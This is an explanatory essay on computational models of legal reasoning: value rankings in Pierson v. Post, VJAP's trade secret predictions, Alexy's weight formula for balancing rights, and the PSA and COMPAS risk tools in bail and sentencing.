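Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld instead started from the value preferences and had a theorem prover derive the ruling. LogiKEy is their method for building and testing legal and ethical theories inside Isabelle, the proof software that Rizaldi and colleagues used for traffic rules. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor are computer scientists, and Lomfeld is a lawyer and legal philosopher whose theory of values they encoded.

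Lomfeld's theory has four basic values: freedom, security, utility and equality. Pairs of these values form more specific principles, such as legal certainty (which Lomfeld calls stability) and a person's will. The theory treats a legal rule as a conditional preference, in which one party's principle outranks the other's in certain circumstances. It uses no numbers, unlike theories that balance principles by weight.

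In simplified form, the argument for Pierson is:

```
1. The fox was roaming free and was nobody's pet,
   so this case is about taking a wild animal.
2. In such cases, certainty for one party
   outranks the will of the other.
3. Post pursued the fox, so Post intended to have it.
   A ruling for Post would serve Post's will.
4. Pierson caught the fox, so Pierson possessed it.
   A ruling for Pierson would serve certainty.
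5. The court must rule for one of them and not both.
   THEREFORE the court should rule for Pierson.
```

Isabelle's automated tools found this proof without help. The ranking can be reversed by changing only line 2, to "the will of one party outranks certainty for the other". Lines 3 and 4 have the same form, so the same reasoning then leads to a ruling for Post.

In their own argument for Post, Benzmüller and colleagues deny that a fox is roaming free when a professional hunter and hounds are chasing it, so line 2 no longer applies. They also add a rule that, in hunting, the values of will and economic efficiency together outrank certainty, because hunters protect farms from foxes. The prover confirmed the ruling for Post in about 20 seconds.

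Both arguments are valid, and the researchers checked that the assumptions behind each are consistent. The prover therefore cannot determine who should have won, but it shows a judge the premises to accept or reject. A judge might well reject the premise that Post was a professional, since he was a wealthy man's son out with a hunting party.

The formal version also fails to fully distinguish certainty from efficiency, because it stores each principle as an unordered pair of values and both are the pair of security and utility. The program can separate them only by the party they belong to, so the preference for efficiency over certainty is partly a preference for Post over Pierson. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a later version could use the order of the pair to distinguish the two principles.

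The same general knowledge also covers the case of Chester, a parrot who escaped from the ASPCA, an animal welfare charity. A man named Conti caught him, but the court returned the parrot to the charity. In the encoding, a separate rule for domestic animals ranks the owner's reliance and continued responsibility above the captor's certainty.

### Trade secrets: 121 real cases

*Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (Grabmair, 2016) tested value-based reasoning on a much larger set of cases. Experts on earlier projects had used 26 factors to describe American trade secret cases. Grabmair kept the 121 cases that had at least one factor favoring each side, since the others need no balancing. The plaintiff won 74 of them.

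Grabmair's program, VJAP, uses four values: the plaintiff's property, confidentiality, fair competition, and the public's freedom to use public information. Grabmair specified which values each factor affects, and the program learned from past cases how strong each effect is. For a new case, it builds a network of arguments for both sides and calculates a confidence score for the plaintiff's claim. If the score is above 0.5, it predicts that the plaintiff will win.

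VJAP looks for precedents with the same trade-off between values, even if the facts differ. In one case, the plaintiff had a unique product, but the secret consisted of information about customers and suppliers. VJAP cited an earlier case about another unique product, which people could have reverse-engineered. The defendants relied on different facts, but both could argue that the plaintiff's property interest was weak and that the public had a strong interest in using the information. A search for shared factors would have found only the uniqueness of the products, which favours the plaintiff.

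Grabmair tested each method by predicting every case after training on the other 120:

| Method | Correct out of 121 |
|---|---|
| Always predict that the plaintiff wins | 74 |
| VJAP without precedents | 86 |
| VJAP | 96 |
| Adding up the value weights, with no arguments | 97 |
| VJAP, citing only earlier cases | 102 |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method | 102 |

VJAP's best version therefore matched naive Bayes and also produced written arguments that a lawyer could dispute. When Grabmair trained the methods on only four fifths of the cases at a time, naive Bayes did slightly better, at 85.1% against 82.1%. Grabmair ran no significance tests because the collection was small and not a random sample. He had also used nine of the cases to guide the program's development. The best version cited only earlier cases but learned its weights from later ones too, so it was not forecasting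 in the ordinary sense.

### Fair trials at the European Court of Human Rights

Collenette and colleagues encoded Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. They built their Prolog program from the law and legal guides to it, without training it on past cases. A lawyer answers questions about the facts. The program uses the answers to determine the factors, then uses the factors to resolve issues such as whether the trial was fair and public, and from those issues determines whether there was a violation. It prints its reasoning at each step.

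The researchers tested the program on 30 new cases, half of them violations, after reading each judgment and entering the factors by hand. The program got 29 right. They compared this with an earlier machine-learning system that had been right in 84% of 80 Article 6 cases. Another, JURI Says, originally had a reported success rate between 70% and 85%, but by mid-2022 its rate on new cases was only 59%. Both machine-learning systems were much simpler than today's language models.

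The comparison makes the symbolic program look better than it is, because people had done the hardest part of the task. The program counts a trial as fair and public only if the trial meets all six conditions, including a reasonable length, an impartial tribunal and equal treatment of the parties. Once someone enters an answer that makes one condition fail, the program finds a violation without weighing anything else. It also assumes there was no violation unless a factor shows otherwise, which explains its perfect score on the other 15 cases.

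The factors came from judgments that the court wrote after making its decision. Collenette and colleagues object that a court may describe the facts in a way that points towards the outcome. They raise this objection against machine-learning systems, but it applies equally to people who extract factors from the same judgments.

They also built a web tool for a more routine question, whether the court will consider an application at all. The court rejects about 90% of applications as inadmissible. Most of the 14 human rights lawyers who tried the tool agreed that it would save them time, and one wanted it to cite the most important cases.

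### Wrong reasoning and wrong factors

The program's only mistake was in Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina, where someone had entered a factor that did not belong. Correcting that entry would have produced the right result. It would have been wrong to change the rules, because the reasoning was sound.

The best version of VJAP made 19 mistakes. Experts labeled the factors in each case, so most of these mistakes probably come from the weights or from facts that none of the 26 factors captures. Some of the experts' labels may also have been wrong. A researcher can check for this by having lawyers review the factors in each failed case and then running the program again. If the prediction is still wrong, the fault lies in the reasoning or the list of factors.

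In court decision support, grounding means assigning factors to a case, which can be difficult even when the facts are clear. CATO has one factor for information that someone could obtain by reverse engineering and another for information that the defendant actually obtained that way, and a hurried reader could easily confuse them. An early program that assigned trade secret factors from written descriptions did much worse than the program that used factors to predict outcomes. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, report two studies in which people labelled cases to train and test systems that predict and explain outcomes. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) examines language models for internal signals that correspond to CATO's factors.

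### Giving machines norms case by case

Ilaria Canavotto, John Horty and Eric Pacuit want to use the reason model outside the law. Common-law courts build up rules from many separate decisions, without anyone having to write the whole system in advance. In a talk included in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues), Canavotto outlined how a machine could acquire norms the same way. The proposed application is a robot childminder.

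Suppose a child asks a robot whether she can play outside after dinner. She has finished her homework, but it is getting dark. One parent says yes because the homework is finished, so the robot records that finished homework outranks darkness. The next evening she has finished her homework again, but it is dark and raining. The precedent does not settle this case, so the robot asks the other parent, who says no because of the rain. The robot now ranks rain above finished homework, and neither parent has contradicted the other. If the third evening is dark but dry and she has finished her homework, the robot must let her go out.

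GenEth searches for a new principle whenever an ethicist adds a case that the old one does not fit. Under the reason model, by contrast, earlier priorities stay in place and each decision adds to them. Several people can contribute without agreeing on a general theory, as long as nobody contradicts an earlier decision. But a careless early answer constrains everyone until somebody overrules it, and the robot still needs an answer when it meets a new combination of factors and nobody is available. Both methods assume that a factor always favors the same side, which particularists deny.

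The Vienna science fund WWTF describes a related project by Horty, the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis. They plan to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form machines can use, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

In work presented in June 2025, Rotolo and colleagues add duties to precedents. They object that earlier models treat a case as a single link between its facts and the winner. Their model uses defeasible deontic logic to record who owes what to whom. In their example, everyone must act in good faith. If a contract is valid, the defendant must pay the plaintiff. If it is void and the parties have acted in good faith, the defendant may withhold payment. A program that recorded only "the defendant won" could not distinguish a defendant who may withhold payment from one who has already paid.

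In their framework, the reason for a decision is the smallest chain of such rules that justifies it. A second layer of reasoning compares the chains from different cases to resolve an undecided one. Earlier models often assumed that precedents never conflict and that every factor's direction is known, but Rotolo and colleagues drop both assumptions because real collections of cases rarely meet them. They intend the framework partly as a check on machine-learning systems that predict judgments. If a system predicted that a defendant would lose, for example, a court could ask whether any chain of duties from past cases supports that result.

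### Are the values read in afterwards?

Researchers who encode a famous case already know who won, so they can choose values that make the result look reasoned. The legal realists argued something similar about judges, as Hude explains in *Toward a Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Structure and Process International Tax Law*: that they decide according to their own preferences or wider political considerations and find legal reasons later.

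The fox case partly supports this suspicion. The historian Bethany Berger argues that the dispute was really about who controlled the town's common land. Pierson's family had inherited special rights in it, while Post's hunt was a display of wealth. None of the encodings includes a factor for that. But the conflict between certainty and useful effort does come from the opinions themselves, where Tompkins and Livingston both wrote about it.

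The objection is stronger against the precise rankings. Benzmüller and colleagues say that they revised their definition of promoting a value many times while testing it on the wild-animal cases, so reaching the correct rulings in those cases is weak evidence for the definition. Grabmair's program learned its weights afresh in each of the 121 runs. Although the runs shared nearly all their training cases, the weight for how strongly a non-competition agreement protects confidentiality ended up almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so the past cases did not determine it.

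Success on unseen cases is a better defence, because nobody can tailor an explanation to a result they have not seen. VJAP did far better than always choosing the plaintiff, but naive Bayes did equally well using the factors without any values, so the result mostly supports the factors. The best evidence for values is that precedents, which VJAP finds through shared value trade-offs, raised its score from 86 to 96. This evidence is ambiguous, though, because simply adding up the weights gave 97. A clearer test would fix a ranking in advance and apply it to new cases with combinations of factors not found in any precedent.

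A defender of value rankings can also drop the claim about what motivated the original judges. Hart thought the realists exaggerated judges' freedom, because existing law limits their discretion even in hard cases. If later courts must follow the reason given in an opinion or explain why they depart from it, that reason constrains them even if the first judge came up with it after reaching a decision.

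For judicial decision support, this is a good enough defence, provided that the software doesn't present one ranking as the only one the precedents allow. In the dispute between the fisherman and the tourist, it should show the judge both rankings and both results, and let the judge choose.

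## Alexy's weight formula for conflicts of rights

The value rankings in the fox case settle a conflict by putting one value first. Many constitutional courts instead use a test called proportionality, weighing how much a measure restricts one right in the particular case against how much it protects the other. This lets them avoid a fixed ranking of free speech above privacy, or health above property.

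### Four steps

*Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (2022) sets out the parts of the test, with reference to the European Convention on Human Rights. In simplified form, a law that limits a right must meet four conditions:

- **Legitimate aim:** The law has a permissible purpose.
- **Suitability:** It actually helps to achieve that purpose.
- **Necessity:** No equally effective law would restrict the right less.
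- **Balance:** The benefit is in proportion to the harm to the right.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went through these steps when tobacco companies challenged a duty to print health warnings on their products. Protecting health was a legitimate aim, the warnings served that aim, and the court saw no milder measure that would protect health equally well. The duty interfered only slightly with the companies' freedom to do business, while the dangers of smoking were great, so the court considered the result of the balancing obvious.

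The first three steps mostly depend on law and facts, such as whether warnings work. The fourth requires comparing unlike things, and the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a formula for doing so.

### The formula

Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, starts from what he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. The full formula is:

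```
            I1 × W1 × R1
weight  =  --------------
            I2 × W2 × R2
```

Side 1 is the right that the measure restricts, and side 2 is the right or public interest that it protects. I1 is how severely the measure interferes with the first right. I2 is how badly the second right or interest would suffer if the measure were dropped. Each is 1 for light, 2 for moderate or 4 for serious.

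W is a principle's abstract weight, its importance apart from any particular case, measured on the same scale. Life, for example, weighs more than the general freedom to do as one likes. In *Abstract Weight Revisited*, García-Yzaguirre interprets abstract weight as a default priority of one principle over another, which other considerations can defeat. Many constitutional rights have equal abstract weight, and when two such rights conflict, their W's cancel out.

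R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. It is 1 if they are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false.

If the result is above 1, the restricted right takes precedence and the measure is unconstitutional; below 1, the measure stands. With equal abstract weights and certain facts, three of the nine possible pairs of ratings tie at exactly 1. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that an interference is disproportionate only if it outweighs the aim, so a tie leaves the measure in place. Alexy sees ties as important for dividing power between courts and legislatures because they leave room for discretion.

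### The satirists and the reserve officer

Alexy's main example involves the German satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The magazine complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which weighed its freedom of expression against the officer's right to have his personality respected.

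The court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression, mainly because they might discourage the magazine from publishing similar work. It considered the harm to the officer from the insult "Born Murderer" moderate at most, because the phrase belonged to a series of jokes about people's names at birth, in which the federal president was a "born Citizen". It found "Cripple" humiliating and considered it a serious violation.

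The court used words rather than numbers. The table puts its ratings on Alexy's scale, with equal abstract weights and certain facts, and then changes one rating at a time by a single step:

| Insult and ratings | Harm to expression | Harm to the officer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Born Murderer", court's ratings | 4 | 2 | 2, magazine wins |
| Insult serious instead | 4 | 4 | 1, tie |
| Damages moderate instead | 2 | 2 | 1, tie |
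| "Cripple", court's ratings | 4 | 4 | 1, tie |
| Insult moderate instead | 4 | 2 | 2, magazine wins |
| Damages moderate instead | 2 | 4 | ½, officer wins |

The damages stand if there is a tie, so either change for the first insult would have reversed the decision on it. Some disagreements would not change the outcome, however. If the joke did only light harm, the result would be 4 and the magazine would still win.

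The court rated the damages as serious partly because of a prediction about how the magazine would behave. If that prediction is plausible but not certain, R1 falls to ½, and the result for "born Murderer" drops from 2 to 1. The magazine would then lose on both insults, even though the court valued satire and the officer's feelings the same as before.

The officer kept his damages for "cripple" only because ties favour the measure under review. Alexy thinks this insult was very serious because it attacked the officer's dignity. To express such differences, he divides each of the three grades into three more, with values that double from 1 to 256. If the insult scored 256 and the damages scored 64, the lowest serious grade, the officer would win without needing the tie rule. But Alexy admits that people sometimes struggle to tell even light from serious, and he thinks a scale much finer than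 nine grades would be incomprehensible.

### A judgment already made

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that courts have no rational standards for weighing rights, so they do it arbitrarily or out of habit. The lawyer Bernhard Schlink thought balancing comes down to subjective evaluation. If they are right, the formula only records in numbers what a judge has already decided.

Alexy accepts that the formula doesn't justify the ratings, but points out that deductive logic doesn't justify its premises either. A judge can deduce that someone who killed a sleeping person committed murder, but must still defend the definition of murder used. Similarly, the formula shows which judgments a court has to defend, and courts do give reasons for them. This reply works well for the *Titanic* case, where someone who disagrees about "born Murderer" knows to argue about whether the joke made the insult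 less harmful.

The formula works less well for Alexy's cannabis example. The Constitutional Court upheld a criminal ban although the evidence that public health required it was only plausible. Alexy uses the formula to infer a rating that the court had not stated. The restriction of liberty was certain, so R1 is 1, while R2 is ½. Even if the danger to health was serious, the bottom of the fraction is at most 4 × ½ = 2. Since the court upheld the ban, the top can't be more than 2, so the restriction of liberty must have been moderate at most.

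Here the rating is derived from the verdict, so it can't justify it. The calculation is still useful as a check on consistency, because a court that later called the same restriction serious would have to explain why the ban should stand. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* adds that Alexy's theory only partly describes the court's practice, and fits poorly where the court strikes down a statute.

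Dragana Savić, in an abstract for LEGARG's *13th Legal Argumentation Conference 2025* (2025), argues that both the formula and AI tools for balancing lose the context and meaning on which justice depends. In the *Titanic* case, context did affect the result, since the surrounding jokes lowered the rating. But a program that received only the number 2 would have no information about the jokes, so it could not detect if the next case lacked them.

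### Apples, oranges and the constitution

Another objection is that a joke and a payment of 12,000 marks have no common unit. Alexy replies that courts compare how much each matters from the point of view of the constitution, and that a scale such as light, moderate and serious makes this comparison possible. People may disagree about what the constitution requires, but they are still disagreeing about the same thing.

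Alexy cites the American legal scholar Alexander Aleinikoff for the objection, but *On Apples and Oranges* (2013) points out that Aleinikoff held a subtler view. Apples and oranges can be compared by price, for example. The difficulty for Aleinikoff was deriving a scale that doesn't depend on the judges' own preferences. Alexy's reply shows that comparison is possible, but it doesn't fully resolve this difficulty. Two judges can both take the constitution's point of view and still rate the same insult differently, and the constitution contains no table of ratings to settle their disagreement.

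### Why multiply?

Thomas Riehm has argued that Alexy's construction of the scale is not transparent and that the arithmetic is faulty. Alexy considered using 1, 2 and 3 and subtracting one side from the other. With three grades and no other factors, this gives the same winners and ties as doubling the values at each grade and dividing. He preferred doubling because he thinks rights resist interference more and more strongly as it becomes more severe. On the nine-grade scale, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street scores 256 by division but 8 by subtraction.

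That is a reason for the numbers to grow quickly, but it doesn't explain why one grade of doubt should exactly offset one grade of severity. The formula has this effect because its values double or halve at each step. If "serious" were worth 3 instead of 4, the *Titanic* results would be 1.5 and 1, with the same winners. But the cannabis ban, with a moderate restriction of liberty, would score 2 ÷ (3 × ½), or about 1.33, and would be unconstitutional.

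Alexy would say that the numbers only illustrate judgments that nobody can measure precisely. A judge can treat them as illustrations, but a program has to calculate with whatever numbers it receives, as the Munich planner does with its weights for crash risk. As an alternative to multiplication, *A dynamic model for balancing values* (Maranhão, de Souza and Sartor, 2021) proposes adding up a measure's effects on different values, with weights for importance and factors that strengthen or weaken each effect.

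### Comparing without numbers

In *The Logic of Proportionality* (2013), Giovanni Sartor argues that courts can reason about quantities without assigning numbers to them. People can see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either, and experiments suggest that rats and pigeons can compare amounts and rates of reward. Sartor thinks judges estimate gains and losses to values in a similar way, and that their estimates must still obey arithmetic.

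In this account, a judge estimates how much a measure raises or lowers each value, as a share of the most that could realistically be achieved. The same loss usually matters more when little of the value is left. For example, losing a tenth of full privacy is worse for people who have half of it than for those who have nearly all of it. The judge then considers whether the gains outweigh the losses, given each value's importance. A more important value can therefore be outweighed if the measure hardly affects it.

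Some cases need no weighing. Suppose a legislature extends copyright from 70 to 90 years after an author's death, and the extra years give nobody a further incentive to write. The public loses access to knowledge and gains nothing, so the extension is unsuitable however important each value is.

Past decisions can settle other cases. Suppose a court has ruled that storing the DNA of people accused of crimes for ten years harms privacy more than it helps security. A new law would store every citizen's DNA for twenty years. If everyone agrees that this multiplies the harm to privacy by more than it multiplies the benefit to security, the new law must be disproportionate too under any weights consistent with the first ruling, so nobody has to specify them. A program could check this inference. But if the security benefit had grown by the larger factor, the earlier ruling would not settle the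 case.

Sartor's approach avoids the choice between 3 and 4, but it still adds gains and losses across different values, so it needs a common scale as much as Alexy's does. Sartor concedes that the starting estimates may vary from judge to judge. He hypothesizes that experience, legal texts and precedents bring them closer together.

Once a court has balanced two interests, it can turn the result into a rule. Sartor discusses *Costa and Pavan v. Italy*, in which a couple who both carried a serious genetic disease wanted their embryos tested before implantation. The European Court of Human Rights held that Italy's ban on such tests was disproportionate in their case, but stated no general rule. It could have stated a narrow rule against bans for couples who already had a child with this disease, a broader one covering anyone at risk of passing on a genetic disease, or one that even covered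 people choosing a child's sex. Any of these rules would let a later judge, or a symbolic system, check a few predicates instead of balancing again. But the court would have to decide how far to generalise, which requires more balancing.

### Software that balances

No court appears to have used software based on these ideas to decide a case. Researchers have tested a few models, mostly on a small scale.

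*Towards a simple mathematical model for the legal concept of balancing* (Zufall, Kimura and Peng, 2022) presents a model for weighing a person's privacy against the public's access to information online. The model takes three inputs: how well known the person is, how public the subject matter is, and how long ago the events happened. It doesn't combine them with Alexy's formula. Instead, the researchers fitted a curve to outcomes that one German lawyer supplied for 150 combinations of the inputs, based on standards in case law. The model's output runs from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 favours access. When the researchers predicted each outcome from a curve fitted to the other 149, the average error was 0.07.

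Zufall and colleagues then tried the model on a real dispute. The former managing director of a large regional association wanted a search engine to remove results about the association's financial trouble. They rated the director's prominence at 0.6 and the public nature of the subject at 0.82, and counted six years since the events. The model gave 0.513, which narrowly favoured access. Germany's Federal Supreme Court had also rejected the request.

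This is weak evidence, because the average error is more than five times the margin of 0.013. Under the published formula, a prominence of 0.55 would have given 0.49 and reversed the result. Counting seven years instead of six would also have reversed it. That count would be easy to justify, since the financial trouble began in 2011 and the researchers counted up to a judgment in 2018.

Zufall and colleagues say that Grabmair's program for trade secret disputes built on Alexy's formula. The program's test, on 121 cases, was much larger, but the cases were disputes between businesses, not challenges to laws that restrict constitutional rights.

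Araszkiewicz, Zurek and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, add a minimum level of protection for every value. They illustrate their model with a simplified version of a dispute in Kraków, where the regional parliament banned coal and wood heating to reduce smog. Owners of coal stoves objected that this violated their property rights and treated them unequally, but the courts upheld the ban. The researchers assigned all the numbers themselves:

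| | Property | Equality | Health | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| No limits on stoves | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Compulsory filters | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Ban | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Having no limits fails to meet the minimums for health and the environment. The model compares the other two options by how far they exceed each minimum, and gives extra credit for improving a value that is barely above it. The ban wins, as it did in court. The minimums prevent a large gain for one value from making up for nearly destroying another, which Alexy's basic formula doesn't rule out. They also mean that a single rating can decide the result. If the ban scored 0.5 on property, as a family with a new coal stove might think it should, the model would reject it however much it improved the air.

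Language models can be used to apply the test without numbers. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026) gives them written instructions for free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model must identify the interference, check for a legitimate aim and then assess whether the restriction was necessary and proportionate. If national courts have already balanced the rights by the European court's criteria, the model should depart from their result only for strong reasons. A lawyer can read and correct these instructions, but the model must still decide what counts as a strong reason, much as a judge must choose the ratings in Alexy's formula.

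## The Public Safety Assessment in bail hearings

Perhaps no court uses software built on Alexy's formula, but many American courts use simpler arithmetic soon after an arrest. At a bail hearing, a judge weighs the liberty of someone who is still presumed innocent against the risk that this person will miss court or commit a crime before trial. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a public formula to estimate that risk from the person's age and record. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the PSA, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) helps courts use it. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the tool statewide, and many counties and cities in other states also use it.

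### Nine factors and three results

The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a flag for people at higher risk of arrest for a violent offence. Its points come from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old called Daniel for shoplifting. He is awaiting trial on another charge, has one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour, and missed a court date last year. The last row gives his totals:

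| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
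| Missed court in the past two years | 2 (4 if more than once) | 1 (2 if more than once) | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| **Daniel** | **4** | **7** | **2** |

Under the PSA's conversion tables, Daniel's 4 points for failing to appear become a score of 4, and his 7 points for a new arrest become a score of 5. His 2 points in the last column are too few for the violence flag.

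APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to add up the points by hand. It also requires every report to include the person's result on each factor, so Daniel's lawyer can check the sum and spot a wrong entry. This was much harder with the faulty calculator in the Form E divorce software.

### From scores to conditions

Each jurisdiction turns the two scores into a recommendation using its own table, which matches every combination of scores to a level of supervision. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, a 2022 study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, notes that the court, prosecutors and public defenders choose the recommendations together.

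Daniel's scores therefore have different consequences in different places. Tuolumne County (2024) in California would put him on the third of four levels, with automated check-ins. In neighbouring Calaveras County, the *Sample Release Matrix* puts him on the second of three. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* puts him on the highest of three, with weekly check-ins. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts him on the fourth of five, with two meetings and two phone calls a month.

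If police had arrested Daniel just after his 23rd birthday, he would have had 5 points instead of 7 toward his new-arrest score, making that score 4. In Boone County, that would drop him to the middle level, with check-ins twice a month, but in New Orleans it would make no difference.

The same score can also correspond to different arrest rates. Tuolumne County uses figures from the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, where 55% of people with Daniel's score for a new arrest stayed arrest-free. Boone County's table gives 74%. On either figure, someone with the second-highest score is more likely than not to avoid a new arrest.

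### Where the moral choices are

The PSA is a points system fitted to data. Researchers studied past cases (1.5 million according to the 2016 document, about 750,000 according to APPR now) and gave more points to factors with a stronger link to each outcome. The program adds up those points and does no logical reasoning. It has no rules about what a court owes a defendant, and it cannot derive that Daniel ought to go free.

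People made the moral choices when they picked the factors, the cut-offs and the local tables. Daniel's pending charge adds 3 points, the most of any item in his score. People with pending charges may be arrested more often, but he is presumed innocent of that charge too, and a correlation cannot settle whether it should count against him. His age adds 2 points, although he can't change it. The PSA leaves out race, but convictions and arrests depend partly on where police patrol and whom they stop. It also predicts arrests rather than crimes.

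There is disagreement about how the tables should treat serious charges. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* notes that a person with no record who is charged with a first-degree violent offence will score very low. Many areas therefore add guidance for these cases. But APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises against raising the level automatically for serious charges, because this undermines the research behind the tool and judges should decide each case individually. It also says that no table should recommend detention. New Orleans raises anyone with a violence flag by one level and sends people at its top level to a detention hearing.

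### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the tool in a rare randomised trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge and the lawyers received the PSA scores and a recommendation in a random half of first hearings. In the other half, they received neither. The judge, a court commissioner, could release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or set cash bail.

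Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it effectively random whether the judge received the PSA, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). With or without the PSA, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

The scores changed decisions modestly. Among people who, like Daniel, scored 5 for risk of a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58% without it. Most of that difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less.

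Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) published counts from an interim set of 1,891 first arrests, which show how often judges did what the PSA recommended:

| PSA's recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

Judges who saw a recommendation for cash bail rejected it almost half the time. Judges set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the PSA, so in these data the tool mostly changed which defendants had to pay.

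None of this led to measurably better or worse outcomes. In the full trial, 28% of people in the PSA group were arrested for a new offence, against 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant effect on violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

They offer two tentative explanations. First, the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores for failing to appear missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Second, bail may have had little effect on behavior. By their estimate, only about 5% of people would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if required to pay bail. If that is right, even perfect predictions could not have helped much, because the bail decision hardly affected what people did. A court that put the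 scores to better use, such as deciding who needs help getting to hearings, might see different results.

### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the interim data to examine who made fewer mistakes. They counted it as a mistake to set cash bail for someone who would have stayed arrest-free on a signature bond, or to give a signature bond to someone who was then arrested.

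Unnecessary cash bail cannot be observed directly, because nobody knows what a person who received cash bail would have done without it. Random assignment still makes it possible to compare how often it happens with and without the PSA. The two halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges with the PSA correctly release 2 percentage points more of these people, they must also set unnecessary bail for 2 points fewer.

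Judges made about as many mistakes with the PSA as without it. Judges made the final decision in every hearing in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only use the data to calculate the best and worst results possible from following the PSA alone. Even so, they found that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed. For non-white people, it would also have led to more mistakes overall than judges made without the PSA.

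Whether that makes the judge better depends on how bad each mistake is, which statistics cannot determine. The analysis clearly favours the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive.

These results cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and the PSA was not designed to decide alone. The harshness also may not come from the points, because Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the final recommendation, which Dane County could have made more lenient by changing its table. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses data from the same trial to look for better scoring and recommendation rules that are just as easy to read.

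Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model much weaker than those of late 2026. Like the PSA's recommendations, Llama 3's were harsher than the judges' decisions. A stronger model might do better, but the judges also had the police account and the lawyers' arguments, which neither the PSA nor Llama 3 received.

### COMPAS and the Loomis case

Daniel could do much less with a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats its formula as a trade secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white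 defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, so a judge could read it the same way for both.

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS in *State v. Loomis*. A judge had mentioned Eric Loomis's high score when sentencing him to prison, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the company calculated it. The court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it held that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings about the secret formula and possible bias against minorities.

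A defendant can challenge how an input was used as well as whether it was correct. Daniel can find out that his age moved him up a level and argue that it should not have, whereas Loomis could correct a wrong age but could not find out how much his age affected his score.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different things, and a tool usually cannot satisfy both. Suppose a tool flags people as high risk in two groups of 100:

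| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and arrested again | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but not arrested again | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flagged people arrested again | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of people arrested again whom the tool missed | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Share of people not arrested again whom the tool flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

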